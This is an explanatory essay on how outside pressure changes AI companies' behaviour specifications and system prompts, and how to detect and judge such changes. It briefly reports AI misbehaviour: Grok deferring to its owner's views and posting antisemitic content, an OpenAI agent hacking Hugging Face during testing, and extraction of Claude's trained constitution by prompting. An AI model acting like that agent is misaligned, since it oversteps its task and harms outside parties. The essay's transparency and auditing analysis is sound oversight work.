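# How political, commercial and regulatory pressure changes the written rules for AI behavior

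## Who writes the rules for AI behavior and who presses for changes

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, write rules for how those models should behave. Some of these rules are in long published documents, and others are in short instructions that accompany every conversation. The companies revise both often, sometimes because a government, a customer, a court or the press wants something different.

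In July 2025 users noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's own posts before answering a controversial question. The Associated Press reported this, and within days xAI added a line telling Grok to rely on its "independent analysis" and not on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI, according to the weblog of independent AI researcher Simon Willison. Few people would object to that line, but a minister, a large customer or Musk himself might get a line changed just as quickly. The new wording might look just as reasonable, so it could be hard for an outsider to tell an acceptable change from an unacceptable one.

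### Four layers of control

Training shapes a model's behavior most deeply. A developer writes a behavior specification ("spec"), a statement of how its models should behave, and trains the model until its answers roughly fit. Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, uses its spec both to produce synthetic data (training examples that a model writes) and to rank candidate responses.

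OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that any employee may propose a change to the company's spec and that a broad group from several departments approves the final text. Legal, communications and global affairs staff all contribute, and they are presumably the first to hear from courts, reporters and governments. An outside demand can therefore enter through the ordinary procedure without any sign that it came from outside.

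Retraining takes time, and OpenAI aims to keep its written rules up to three months ahead of its models, so a change to the rules may not affect ChatGPT's answers for weeks. Returning to an earlier model is quicker. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company withdrew a version of o4-mini in June 2025, less than a week after deploying it, because its monitoring tools had detected more flagged content.

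Outsiders can read the spec if the developer publishes it, but they see very little of the training. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores developers on what they disclose. In the 2025 edition, companies again tended to do poorly on training data, and OpenAI and xAI earned no points for basic information about the model itself. Developers can also keep the spec itself unpublished while they use it. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) describes how Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long account of its values that was not in any system prompt. Anthropic confirmed that the document was part of Claude's training and published it in full in January 2026, about two months after the model's release.

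The system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer places before a conversation to steer the model without retraining it. It can be very specific. Willison quotes a line from the prompt for OpenAI's coding tool Codex that bans talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons and pigeons unless the user's question truly calls for them. One person with the right access can change a system prompt immediately. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* reports that someone at xAI did so at about 3:15 a.m. one day in May 2025, bypassing the company's code review. xAI did not disclose who it was.

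Businesses that build products on a model add their own instructions, so the company that makes the model has to decide which instructions take priority. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) ranks instructions on five levels: root, system, developer (the business customer), user and guideline. Nobody can override a root rule from within a conversation, but OpenAI can override a system-level rule by inserting a message that customers and users may not know exists. OpenAI has promised never to use such messages to deliberately compromise objectivity in its own consumer products, but users who cannot read the messages can check that promise only by examining the model's answers.

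Changing this ranking can matter more than changing any single rule. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, treats the document as three specifications in one: a chain of command, a set of safety rules and a set of performance rules. In September 2025 OpenAI changed the chain of command by placing the top level above the system level, which had previously carried equal authority.

Output filters are separate programs that check a request or an answer and may block it or cut it short. Routers, a related mechanism, pass a conversation to a different model. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that it had been using one to send sensitive conversations, including those with signs of acute distress, to its reasoning models. Engineers can adjust a filter about as fast as any other software, but outsiders mostly have to guess whether one is acting. In July 2025 a user of Grok 4 Heavy, xAI's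 most expensive version, asked for its system prompt and got a refusal or, at times, text that broke off partway. Willison first reported this as a deliberate block, then added that it might be a display bug, and then that the model might only be finding ordinary Grok 4's prompt through a search. He concluded that nobody outside xAI could be sure.

Usage policies govern what customers may do with a model, not how the model itself behaves. A company can revise its policy by posting a new page, which anyone can compare with the old one, but enforcement is harder to observe. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, notes in *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) that OpenAI's usage policy prevails where it conflicts with the Model Spec. OpenAI could therefore narrow what its models are meant to do without changing the spec.

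### What OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI publish

The three companies disclose different layers.

| Company | Behavior specification | System prompt | Record of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Model Spec, first released in 2024, now in the public domain | Not published for ChatGPT's leading models | Spec versions and changelog on GitHub, a public site for code; dated release notes |
| Anthropic | Claude's constitution, current version January 2026, under a public-domain dedication | Published for the Claude website and mobile apps | Dated log of prompt changes |
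| xAI | No detailed one available as of November 2025 | Public GitHub repository for Grok | The repository's history, with at least one known gap |

OpenAI is more open about the text of its spec than about its prompts. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI said it would stop writing a blog post for every update and pointed readers to the spec's website. Its release notes still describe several later updates, including a December 2025 section on users under 18. The notes give less detail about prompts. When OpenAI changed the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant in January 2026, it described the aim (a more conversational tone) but did not include the wording. Business customers who use the models through the API, the interface for software, may also get prompt text they did not write. In August 2025 Willison asked GPT-5 for the current date through the API and got the right one.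 He got the same date in French after adding an instruction to speak French, so something he had not written was still supplying the date.

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues wrote Anthropic's constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) states that the document plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behavior. Anthropic's published system prompts go back to July 2024, so readers can see how they have changed. Willison notes that on November 19, 2025 Anthropic added a passage to the prompts of two models already in service, allowing Claude to insist on "kindness and dignity" from rude users. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) points out that the archive does not cover the API and omits the descriptions of the tools Claude can use.

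xAI began publishing Grok's prompts after the unauthorized edit of May 2025. Neowin called this a first for a leading AI company, which is wrong, since Anthropic had been doing it since August 2024. The larger difficulty came two months later, when Grok produced antisemitic posts and xAI blamed several lines in the prompt. As Willison found, those lines had not been in the prompts xAI had published. He put part of the trouble down to a manual process and urged xAI to update the repository automatically. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute still credited xAI with regularly releasing the full text, while in April 2026 Willison wrote that Anthropic was the only major lab to publish the prompts of its chat products. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. On the July evidence alone, though, a reader should not assume that xAI's public repository matches what is running.

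xAI does publish a risk framework, but it serves another purpose. xAI (2025) sets out in it how the company handles significant and catastrophic risks from its models, and a reader could not use it to check whether a change in Grok's political answers broke a rule.

### Where the pressure comes from

Outside pressure means influence on a rule change from anyone acting outside the developer's own procedure for making it. It comes from six main sources, which differ in what they can do to a company that refuses.

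Legal pressure is the easiest to recognize because the demand is in a public text and the company can usually contest it in court. Some of it concerns the rules directly. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted by the Future of Life Institute, signatories provide a specification that includes the model's principles, their order of priority, the topics it should refuse and the system prompt. Signing is voluntary, though the code exists to help companies meet binding duties. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* describes this as formalizing what developers were already doing. Law can also affect a system prompt indirectly. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended two models for almost three weeks to comply with US export controls. The system prompt of a later model, which Willison reproduces, tells Claude to confirm the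 suspension if asked and to describe the controls fairly, without personal opinions. The government had restricted access to the models, but Anthropic itself wrote the instructions on how to discuss the restriction.

A government can also press for changes as a customer. Executive Order 14319, the 2025 US order on "woke AI", sets conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. In principle, a company that objects to them can give up the sale and keep its rules. Its freedom to do so depends on how much of its business the government controls and whether officials go beyond withholding the contract.

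Officials are jawboning when they informally press a private company to do something they have not ordered by law. An official might publicly criticize a chatbot's answers and mention an investigation or a pending license in the same week. Such a threat may leave no written order to challenge and no clear record of a demand, so jawboning is harder to prove than the other kinds of state pressure.

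Lawsuits and press coverage put pressure on AI companies by costing them money and embarrassing them. One of the three goals at the top of OpenAI's spec is to protect the company's "license to operate" from legal and reputational harm, so if OpenAI amends a rule because of a damaging story, it is pursuing a goal it has declared. A company may not name the story as the cause, however. When xAI changed Grok's instructions in July 2025, it said in an announcement quoted by Willison that it had "spotted" issues.

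Users and competitors constantly press for changes, mostly without threats. OpenAI credited user feedback for the changes in tone it made to GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026. It also cites competition in the spec to justify giving business customers wide latitude, trusting that the overly restrictive ones will do worse in an open market. OpenAI says that public feedback, problems found internally, changes in behavior and safety policy, and new products usually drive amendments. It does not name governments, courts or big customers in that list. Their demands would probably fall under "policy updates", a heading that does not show who wanted the policy.

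The last source of pressure is an owner who bypasses his own staff. An owner is a borderline case of "outside", because he may appoint the managers, dismiss them and rewrite the procedure they follow. If he argues for a change and the usual reviewers approve it, the change has come from inside, even if they were reluctant to disagree with him. If he tells one engineer to edit the prompt overnight, that is outside pressure by the definition above, because he has used his position to avoid the procedure. This leaves a gap where a company has no settled procedure, because the owner has nothing to bypass and the definition covers very little.

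An owner's views can also influence a model's answers without any amendment to its written rules. According to xAI's explanation of Grok 4's searches, which Willison reproduces, the model treated a question about its opinion as a question about what xAI or Musk might have said. If that is right, nobody had to order this, and the July amendment was an attempt to keep the owner's views out of the answers.

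### What legitimacy means for a company's rules

A private company can change its rules without a vote, and hardly anyone asks whether a newspaper changed its style guide or a shop its return policy legitimately. For a behavior specification, a workable definition is that an amendment is legitimate if the people who have to live with it, including those who dislike its content, have good reason to accept how the company made it. This is a stricter standard than legality, since a company may quietly abandon its usual procedure without breaking any law. Whether the rule is good is a separate question, because a bad process sometimes produces a good rule. Taint is the loss of legitimacy an amendment suffers because of how it was made, whatever its content.

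Users can leave a chatbot, just as readers can cancel a newspaper, but leaving is a weaker remedy for rule changes that nobody has noticed than for those people can see. Chatbot users get one answer to one question and usually cannot tell which rule shaped it, whereas a reader can compare two newspapers side by side.

Scale makes this worse. OpenAI writes of systems that interact with "hundreds of millions of users". An amendment that affected only one in a thousand of 300 million users would still change how the model treats 300,000 people, all in the same direction, and on the same day if the change were in the system prompt. Some of those conversations are serious. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan lists users with delusions, children, and government and military work among the high-stakes settings in which developers must decide how a model behaves. He also wants developers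 to report how closely their models follow the spec, since an amendment that is faultless on paper may do little in practice.

OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a constitution and argues that published rules "constrain change by requiring any change to be explicit". A company that takes this seriously should show its users each change and explain it honestly, even when the demand behind it was reasonable.

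This is not a reason for companies to resist all pressure, since a developer that nobody could influence would be answerable only to itself. Developers' own attempts at consultation are still small. Before revising its rules in February 2025, OpenAI ran pilot studies with about 1,000 people and conceded that they did not yet reflect broad perspectives. Press criticism led xAI to correct Grok's instructions in July 2025, and xAI published the new wording. Users would have had much less reason to accept the same wording if a secret threat had produced it.

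Anyone judging an amendment therefore has to establish first what changed and at which layer, then what caused it, and finally whether that cause undermines the change's legitimacy. The last question depends on means, authority, reasons, openness and reach.

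## Establishing what changed and what caused it

The easiest way to start is to compare two dated copies of the same rules. A line-by-line comparison, or diff, marks every word the developer added, removed or moved, so the reader does not have to rely on the developer's own summary. Old editions of OpenAI's spec stay online, including the *Model Spec* (2025) of October 27, and anyone can compare one with its successor.

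### Comparing the texts

OpenAI's October 29, 2026 revision of its Model Spec shows why it helps to compare the old and new texts as well as read the changelog. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), which summarizes the changelog, reports that OpenAI reorganized the spec around five values, added a section on how the model should use context and memory, removed most of the detailed guidance on style, and kept objectivity as a firm default. The blogger thezvi compared the two texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that the "style" cuts included passages about kindness, loving humanity and being curious, which he did not consider matters of style. He also noticed that a rule on controlling side effects, the unintended consequences of a model's actions, had moved from root level to user level, where a user can explicitly override it. The changelog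 entry he quotes lists this change but gives only the new level.

A reorganization on this scale makes the comparison tedious. The program shows a moved paragraph as one deletion and one addition. OpenAI also began calling its model "GPT" instead of "the assistant", which changes lines throughout the document. It helps to make that substitution in the old text first, then search the new text for each paragraph that seems to be missing. The remaining differences are usually short enough to read closely.

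A developer can change what a rule means in practice by changing the example beneath it, so examples deserve as much attention as rules. In an example OpenAI added in October 2026, a user who once described himself as a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. The model is supposed to report what supporters and critics think of the ruling, as it would for anyone else, rather than slant its answer toward his party.

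System prompts are shorter, but a single amendment may be spread over several files. Willison (2025) traced xAI's July 2025 corrections to Grok through GitHub commits, which are dated records of edits. One commit added the line about independent analysis. Another changed a separate file to stop Grok from searching the web for its own identity, because a search for its surname had turned up a meme in which it called itself "MechaHitler". xAI later added the words "even when asked" to that second instruction, so someone who had checked only one file on one day would have missed much of the amendment.

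If a developer publishes nothing, researchers can try to get the model to reproduce its prompt. The output may be incomplete or partly made up, so it is more credible if the same words appear in several fresh conversations. Even then, the text may not come from the current prompt. The long document that Richard Weiss recovered from Claude, for example, came from its training.

The written rules also leave out much of what shapes a model's answers. OpenAI calls its spec "an interface, not an implementation" and does not present it as a full account of its training or of every internal policy. Retraining can therefore shift a model's answers while the spec stays the same. The spec can also change while the model stays the same. When OpenAI finds that the two disagree, it may correct either one, so an amendment may only describe what the model was already doing.

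Software can also add text to a prompt after it leaves the published file. Willison found that GPT-5's API inserts a date, which is a mild example, although users on OpenAI's developer forum complained in February 2026 that an inserted date broke their evaluations. A developer could insert a political instruction the same way. Comparing published prompts also cannot reveal an edit that nobody published, such as the lines xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts.

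Some changes in a model's behavior are accidental. In January 2026 OpenAI reduced GPT-5.2's thinking time on its faster settings and, by its own account, unintentionally reduced it on the "Extended" setting as well. It restored the "Extended" setting on February 4, more than three weeks later. Users who had noticed weaker answers would have found no amendment to the written rules that explained them.

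### Testing behavior before and after

The reader therefore needs to test the model too. The usual method for political topics is paired prompts, which are requests that differ only in political side. A tester might ask for an essay defending the Democrats' healthcare policy and then for one defending the Republicans'. Each essay might look acceptable by itself, but the tester may see by comparing them that one has three detailed paragraphs of argument and the other a few bullet points.

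A before-and-after test depends on an accurate record of what was running. OpenAI's *Changelog* for November 24, 2026 lists an update to "chat-latest", a name that business customers can use to reach the newest model in the paid versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI regularly replaces the model behind the name, so someone who tested it in October and again in December would probably have tested two different models. Testers should record the exact version, the date, the settings and any system prompt, and keep the full answers so others can regrade them.

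The events of October 29, 2026 show how easily a test can mislead. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which copies OpenAI's notices, lists two for that day: the revised spec, and an update to the GPT-6 model in free ChatGPT that made its answers shorter and less flattering. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026) cites OpenAI's safety report for the update's measured effects. On health questions, the average answer shrank from 3,361 to 2,970 characters and the score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. The model also made more factual errors than the October 7 version on all six of OpenAI's measures.

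CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI said at the time that its current models did not yet fully reflect the revision. Anyone who tested free ChatGPT before and after that day could still easily have blamed the new spec for all of these changes. Testers could have used the main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans as a check, because OpenAI left it unchanged. A shift that appeared only in the free version would point to the model update.

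Testers can isolate the effect of a change to a system prompt more easily if the developer has published both versions. They can run the same model through the API with each prompt. Any difference in the answers, apart from chance, then comes from the prompt. The New York Times used a similar method to test Grok.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic measured

Two developers published political evaluations of their own models in the autumn of 2025. OpenAI published *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) on October 9. The company wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics. The five prompts on each topic ranged from an emotionally charged liberal question to an equally charged conservative one. On immigration, the neutral prompt asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative prompt calls the situation an invasion and asks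 why the country does not use its military.

OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5 thinking, grade each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). The grader looked for five faults:

- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying it
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing to engage without a valid reason

The worst-case scores for the older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. OpenAI reported that the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower, a drop of roughly 0.03 to 0.04 on a scale of 0 to 1. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero. Charged prompts brought out moderate bias, and liberal ones affected the answers more than conservative ones.

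The neutral and charged questions in a set can differ in subject as well as slant. In one set about family life, the neutral question is whether young mothers are happy, and the charged liberal question is why conservatives use family values to strip women of their rights. Part of any difference between the answers may therefore come from the subject.

OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed any sign of political bias. But most people are not asking ChatGPT about politics. If, for illustration, one response in a hundred touched on politics, the estimate would mean that less than 1% of political responses showed bias. The evaluation also excluded answers that depend on web search, and its main results are for US English.

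Five weeks later, Anthropic published *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), which used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The tasks ranged from persuasive essays to funny stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on even-handedness, meaning whether both sides got help of similar depth and quality. It also recorded whether the answers acknowledged opposing views and whether the model refused.

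Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic considers the top four roughly equal. The models compared differently on the other measures. For example, Llama 4 acknowledged opposing views in 31% of its answers, close to Grok 4's 34% and Sonnet 4.5's 35%. Anthropic first published the Sonnet 4.5 figure as 28% and corrected it eleven days later, so citations of the evaluation may differ depending on the version used.

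The comparison between companies is weaker than the comparison between Anthropic's own models, because Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Anthropic noted that system prompts can appreciably affect even-handedness, so GPT-5's 89% may not reflect the answers ChatGPT's users were getting. The tests also covered mostly US politics and only single answers to short prompts. A model that drifts toward the user's side over a long conversation could still have scored well.

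Each company wrote its own test, ran it and graded it with one of its own models. Anthropic's results are somewhat reassuring because they put two competitors nominally ahead of Claude. Anthropic also checked the grading with GPT-5, which agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time. But models can agree because they make the same mistakes, so this is better evidence that the grading is consistent than that it is accurate.

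Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes how GPT-5 regraded a sample of 250 prompts that Claude had already graded. The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers in which one only said that the issue was complex and that people disagreed about it. Claude failed such pairs because that answer had not done what the user asked. This disagreement is informative because a developer under pressure to look neutral could score better with a lenient grader by making its model vaguer. Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions, so outsiders can repeat the test and read the answers themselves.

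OpenAI's evaluation could also miss bias in the Model Spec itself, because the company wrote its reference answers to fit the spec and counts a refusal as biased only if the spec does not justify it. If political pressure had slanted the spec, a model that followed it faithfully would still score well. To find out what an amendment did, a tester has to grade the old and new answers by the same criteria, and those criteria should not come from the amended text.

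The same caution applies to Model Spec Evals, a wider set of tests that OpenAI released in March 2026. The tests are meant to cover as many of the spec's statements as possible, with a few examples for each. OpenAI reports that newer models comply better, but concedes that a small part of the improvement comes from measuring older models against more recent policies.

### Independent studies of slant

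Researchers outside the companies have reported less flattering results, partly because they asked different questions. In a study described by Harrison (2025) for the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Andrew Hall, a political economist at the school, and two coauthors had users judge how language models discussed contentious topics. Both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. The researchers could prompt many of the models to take a more neutral stance, and more users trusted the result.

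Because the parties agree, this finding is hard to dismiss as partisan complaint. It came out in May 2025, before either company's evaluation, and does not contradict the developers' figures. A user who reads one answer compares it with his own idea of the political center, while a paired test compares two answers. A model could help both sides equally well and still strike most readers as slanted because of the terms it uses or the facts it mentions first. A perceived slant also does not show that the answer was wrong.

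A third approach is to make the model agree or disagree with short political statements, as the Political Compass test does. OpenAI objects that multiple-choice questions cover too little of how people use ChatGPT. A commenter on the forum post *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* says that models from the same company get inconsistent scores, with GPT-5.6 the farthest left and GPT-4o among the most moderate. The commenter also asks whether a score in the exact middle would be neutrality or a bias toward centrism.

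Nobody has settled how to define or measure political neutrality in AI. Stray's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* called for a clear and practical definition in February 2025. That November, Anthropic wrote that there was no agreed definition of political bias and no consensus on how to measure it. A claim that an amendment made a model "more neutral" means little until the person making it says how they measured neutrality.

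Independent testers also struggle to identify the source of a difference. In *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) had commercial models score 91 model policies, and then 883 further AI policy documents, on five dimensions, such as national security and civil rights. Grok put more than 70% of its weight on a single dimension per bill, while ChatGPT and Claude were more than twice as likely to recognize several goals.

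The Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi behaved similarly to Grok, so the politics of Grok's owner may not explain its result. Carvão and colleagues say that their study cannot separate the effects of training data, fine-tuning, product design, system prompts and ordinary variation between runs. They advise government agencies to record which model and version they used and how they prompted it.

### A worked example with invented numbers

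Suppose a tester has 200 prompts, each in a left-wing and a right-wing version, and gives them to a model before and after an amendment. The numbers are invented. Before the amendment, the model treats the two sides unevenly on 60 of the prompts, or 30%. Afterward it does so on 42, or 21%, a drop of 9 percentage points.

If the tester had drawn a separate set of 200 prompts for each round, the two samples would be independent, and the standard error of the drop would be the square root of (0.30 × 0.70 / 200) + (0.21 × 0.79 / 200), or about 4.3 points. The 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the 9-point drop, would run from roughly 0.5 to 17.5 points, so the amendment might have had a large effect or almost none.

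But the tester used the same prompts twice. A question about abortion that caused trouble in the first round will probably cause trouble in the second, so the two results for each prompt are related and the formula above does not apply. The tester needs a paired test, which follows each prompt from one round to the next:

| | Uneven after | Even after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven before | 36 | 24 | 60 |
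| Even before | 6 | 134 | 140 |
| Total | 42 | 158 | 200 |

The result stayed the same on 170 prompts. Of the other 30, the model improved on 24 and got worse on 6. If the amendment had made no difference, each of those 30 would have been equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about once in 700 tries (McNemar's test). The 95% interval for the drop narrows to about 3.8 to 14.2 points.

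A paired test does not always give a clearer result. If the model had improved on 54 prompts and got worse on 36, the totals would still be 30% and 21%, but the interval would run from slightly below zero to about 18 points. A tester who reports only the two percentages leaves out the counts that distinguish these cases.

Some variation in scores comes from the model writing a new answer every time. Anthropic warns that its own results may fluctuate between runs by somewhat more than its reported intervals suggest. The tester should therefore run the old version twice. If its score moves by several points without any amendment, the 9-point drop is weaker evidence of a real change. Related prompts also make the result look more certain than it is, because 200 prompts on 40 topics contain less independent information than 200 prompts on 200 topics. The calculation above ignores this. The same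 grader should mark both rounds without knowing which is which.

The percentages also do not show which side the model favored. The 60 uneven results might have split evenly between left and right, while the remaining 42 all favored the right. The model would then be uneven less often but far more partisan. Testers should count the results favoring each side separately.

### Finding evidence of the cause

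A well-measured drop shows that the model's behavior changed, but not who wanted the change. To find that out, an investigator needs a timeline, because a demand cannot have caused a decision that the company had already made.

Fortune (2025) presented Anthropic's evaluation of political even-handedness against the background of the Trump administration's intensifying campaign against "woke AI". By Anthropic's account, the company had been training its models to be even-handed since early 2024 and had reported bias assessments for each model since February 2025. The administration's executive order came in July 2025, so it cannot explain why Anthropic started this work. It might still explain why Anthropic automated the test, compared itself with competitors, or published the results that autumn.

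So the parts of one announcement can have different causes, and the investigator should date each part separately and check the dates. Only Anthropic's own statement supports the claim about early 2024. Its archive of system prompts begins in July 2024 and can confirm only what the company put in the prompts. A company may also act on a threat it expects, so pressure may have contributed to a change even if the change came before the formal demand.

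An investigator can easily find a company's stated reasons for a change and compare them with the text of the rules. xAI named two faults in Grok in July 2025, and its edits dealt with both. This is fair evidence that xAI described the purpose of the edits honestly, but it doesn't show that xAI would have made them without the bad press. A reason that fits the text badly can be more revealing. If a company cites user feedback for a rule that follows a ministry's letter almost word for word, the letter is the better explanation.

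Some of the reasons companies give for a change include claims that outsiders can check. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* mentions feedback sessions with users and civil society organizations across the political spectrum, so an investigator could ask the participants when they met and what they requested. In other cases, the only evidence that pressure caused a change is its timing, and the only evidence against is a denial, as TechRadar's *ChatGPT is going to be less constrained on sensitive topics* found with OpenAI's February 2025 spec. The cause then remains an open question until someone finds more evidence.

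Earlier drafts can show whether the wording existed before the demand. If it did, the wording did not come from whoever made the demand, but the demand may have led the company to adopt a draft it had shelved. OpenAI's open internal process ought to leave many drafts and comments, but outsiders normally see only the versions it releases.

Internal messages, meeting notes and edit requests come closest to direct proof that outside pressure caused a change, especially if an engineer cites the outside demand when requesting an edit. Outsiders mostly get these documents through lawsuits, official inquiries and leaks. They need careful reading, since an employee who met with an official may exaggerate how much the meeting mattered. A lack of such documents proves little, because people who expect to be sued tend to talk by phone instead of writing things down.

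It also helps to look at developers who were not under the same pressure. If they made a similar change at about the same time, a shared cause such as new research or user demand becomes more likely. Such developers are hard to find. OpenAI and Anthropic published their evaluations five weeks apart, but both are American companies facing the same administration, so government pressure and ordinary competition explain the similarity equally well. A developer that sells nothing to US agencies would be a better comparison, though it might be copying the market leaders.

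### Following the steps from demand to edit

Political scientists combine such evidence through process tracing. The investigator works out each step by which the supposed cause would have led to the result, then looks for the traces those steps should have left. If a government demand changed a spec, somebody at the company received the demand and passed it to the people who maintain the document. They wrote new wording or revived an old draft, and reviewers approved it.

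For each piece of evidence, the investigator asks how likely it would be if the explanation were false. The company must have known of the demand before it made the edit for the explanation to be true, but this knowledge proves little, since the company knew of many other things too. An odd phrase that appears in both the demand and the final text would be much stronger evidence. The investigator then has to examine the rival explanations just as closely, or the preferred one will be accepted only because the others weren't properly tested.

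OpenAI's October 2026 revision followed growing scrutiny after an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing, according to CNA. CNA also notes that the revision resembles Anthropic's approach. That suggests two outside causes, public criticism and competition. Parts of the text support the first. For example, thezvi quotes a new root-level instruction to treat side effects as real even when the task looks like a simulation or an evaluation. OpenAI would have had less reason to write this without the incident.

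Most of the revision, however, has no obvious connection with the incident. Critics of runaway agents were not asking OpenAI to retire its style guidance, and they are unlikely to have welcomed moving the rule on side effects from root to user level. The incident probably explains only some sentences of the revision, and even that would be less likely if OpenAI had drafted the root-level instruction before the incident.

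Even if the incident led to the instruction, it is unclear whether outside pressure did. The hack gave OpenAI's engineers a practical reason to write the instruction, and it gave outsiders a reason to demand something like it. Either the engineers' own reason or the outside demand might have been enough. The usual test of a cause is whether the result would have happened without it. When two causes are each sufficient, removing either one leaves the result unchanged, so the test wrongly implies that neither mattered.

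It is more useful to ask whether the pressure would have been enough by itself, whether the people who made the decision acted on it, and which features of the amendment would have been different without it. Suppose a developer plans to relax a rule in June for product reasons. In March a minister threatens the company, and in April it relaxes the rule more broadly than it had planned. A draft from February shows the original wording and date. The developer would have relaxed the rule anyway, so the threat did not cause the decision to relax it, but it probably explains why the change came two months early and went further than the draft.

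## Tests for when pressure makes a change illegitimate

Suppose an investigator has shown that a minister's threat made a developer relax a rule earlier and more broadly than it had planned. Two people could accept that finding and still disagree about whether anything is wrong with the new rule, because they may have different ideas of what makes a rule legitimate.

### Four views of pressure

Some people think that only the content of a rule matters. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to reject a claim because of where it came from, and a rule against flattering users works equally well whether an engineer, a customer or a senator suggested it. Reversing a good rule to punish the person who demanded it would mostly hurt users. If a regulator bullies a company into fixing a chatbot that gives wrong doses for a medicine, nobody will want the fix undone. Rules about political answers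 are harder to judge, because people don't agree on what a neutral answer is. The origin of such a rule is useful evidence about its content, because whoever forced the change probably expects to benefit from it.

Others think that coercion makes any change illegitimate, even a good one. A contract signed at gunpoint does not bind the signer, even if the price was fair. A company that writes its spec under threat may be telling users something it does not believe, and an official who gets a rule changed by threatening a company learns that threats work. But this test is far too broad. Governments back most laws with fines or worse, and few people would call a ban on using chatbots for fraud illegitimate for that reason.

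A third group argues that elected governments have a better claim than a company to set these rules, because voters can remove a government but not OpenAI's policy staff. They find it odd that a few employees settle what counts as a fair answer on abortion for hundreds of millions of people. This is a good argument for legislation, which legislators debate in public and courts can review. It is a much weaker argument for letting an official phone a company with a demand, since voters cannot judge a demand they never hear about. Elected officials also have a conflict of interest over how a chatbot should describe them.

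Finally, an official who threatens a company has public legitimacy to lose, even if the company's rules have none. A skeptic might say they have none because a company only sells a product and doesn't claim a right to be obeyed, as a state does. The skeptic is right that calling a spec a constitution does not make it one. But companies have also made promises about how they change their rules, such as OpenAI's commitment to make every change explicit, and users can hold them to those promises.

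### Threats, offers and the baseline

If a threat is worse than an offer, we need a way to tell them apart. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* traces much of the modern debate to a 1969 article by the philosopher Robert Nozick. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if he refuses, and an offer is a proposal to make him better off if he agrees. Both definitions need a baseline situation against which to judge "better" and "worse".

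Nozick considered two baselines for telling threats from offers: what would normally happen, and what morality requires. They usually give the same answer. A robber's victim would normally keep his life, and morality requires that too, so "your money or your life" is a threat by either baseline. They give different answers in Nozick's example of a slave owner who beats his slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does a certain task. The proposal is an offer compared with a normal morning, but a threat compared with what the slave is entitled to. Nozick thought the baseline the recipient prefers should decide, and the slave prefers the moral one, so the proposal is a threat.

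A government contract shows why choosing a baseline is difficult. Suppose an agency has renewed a chatbot contract every year and now says it will renew only if the company changes how the chatbot discusses immigration. Judged by what normally happens, this is a threat, because the company would lose a renewal it expected. Judged by what the company is owed, it may be an ordinary offer, because suppliers are not usually entitled to a renewal. But if the law requires the agency to choose suppliers on merit, it is a threat by that standard too. The company would prefer the renewal, so Nozick's rule would make the demand a threat, and it would do the same to many hard bargains. Kiener notes that critics have objected to giving the recipient's preference such a central role.

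The philosopher Alan Wertheimer explicitly made coercion depend on moral judgment. In his theory, a proposal coerces someone only if it is wrongful and the person is morally entitled to give in. If someone threatens to trample your flowers unless you kill a man, the threat is wrongful but does not coerce you, because you may not kill the man. If he threatens to cut off your arm unless you damage a car, you may damage the car, so the threat meets both conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer thought that several baselines were useful and that the right one depends on what is at issue.

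The two prongs separate the official's fault from the company's. A company has a fair excuse for softening a rule about tone if it would otherwise lose its main license. It has a poor excuse for telling users that a massacre never happened, especially if it risked only a small fine. The official would be wrong to make either demand.

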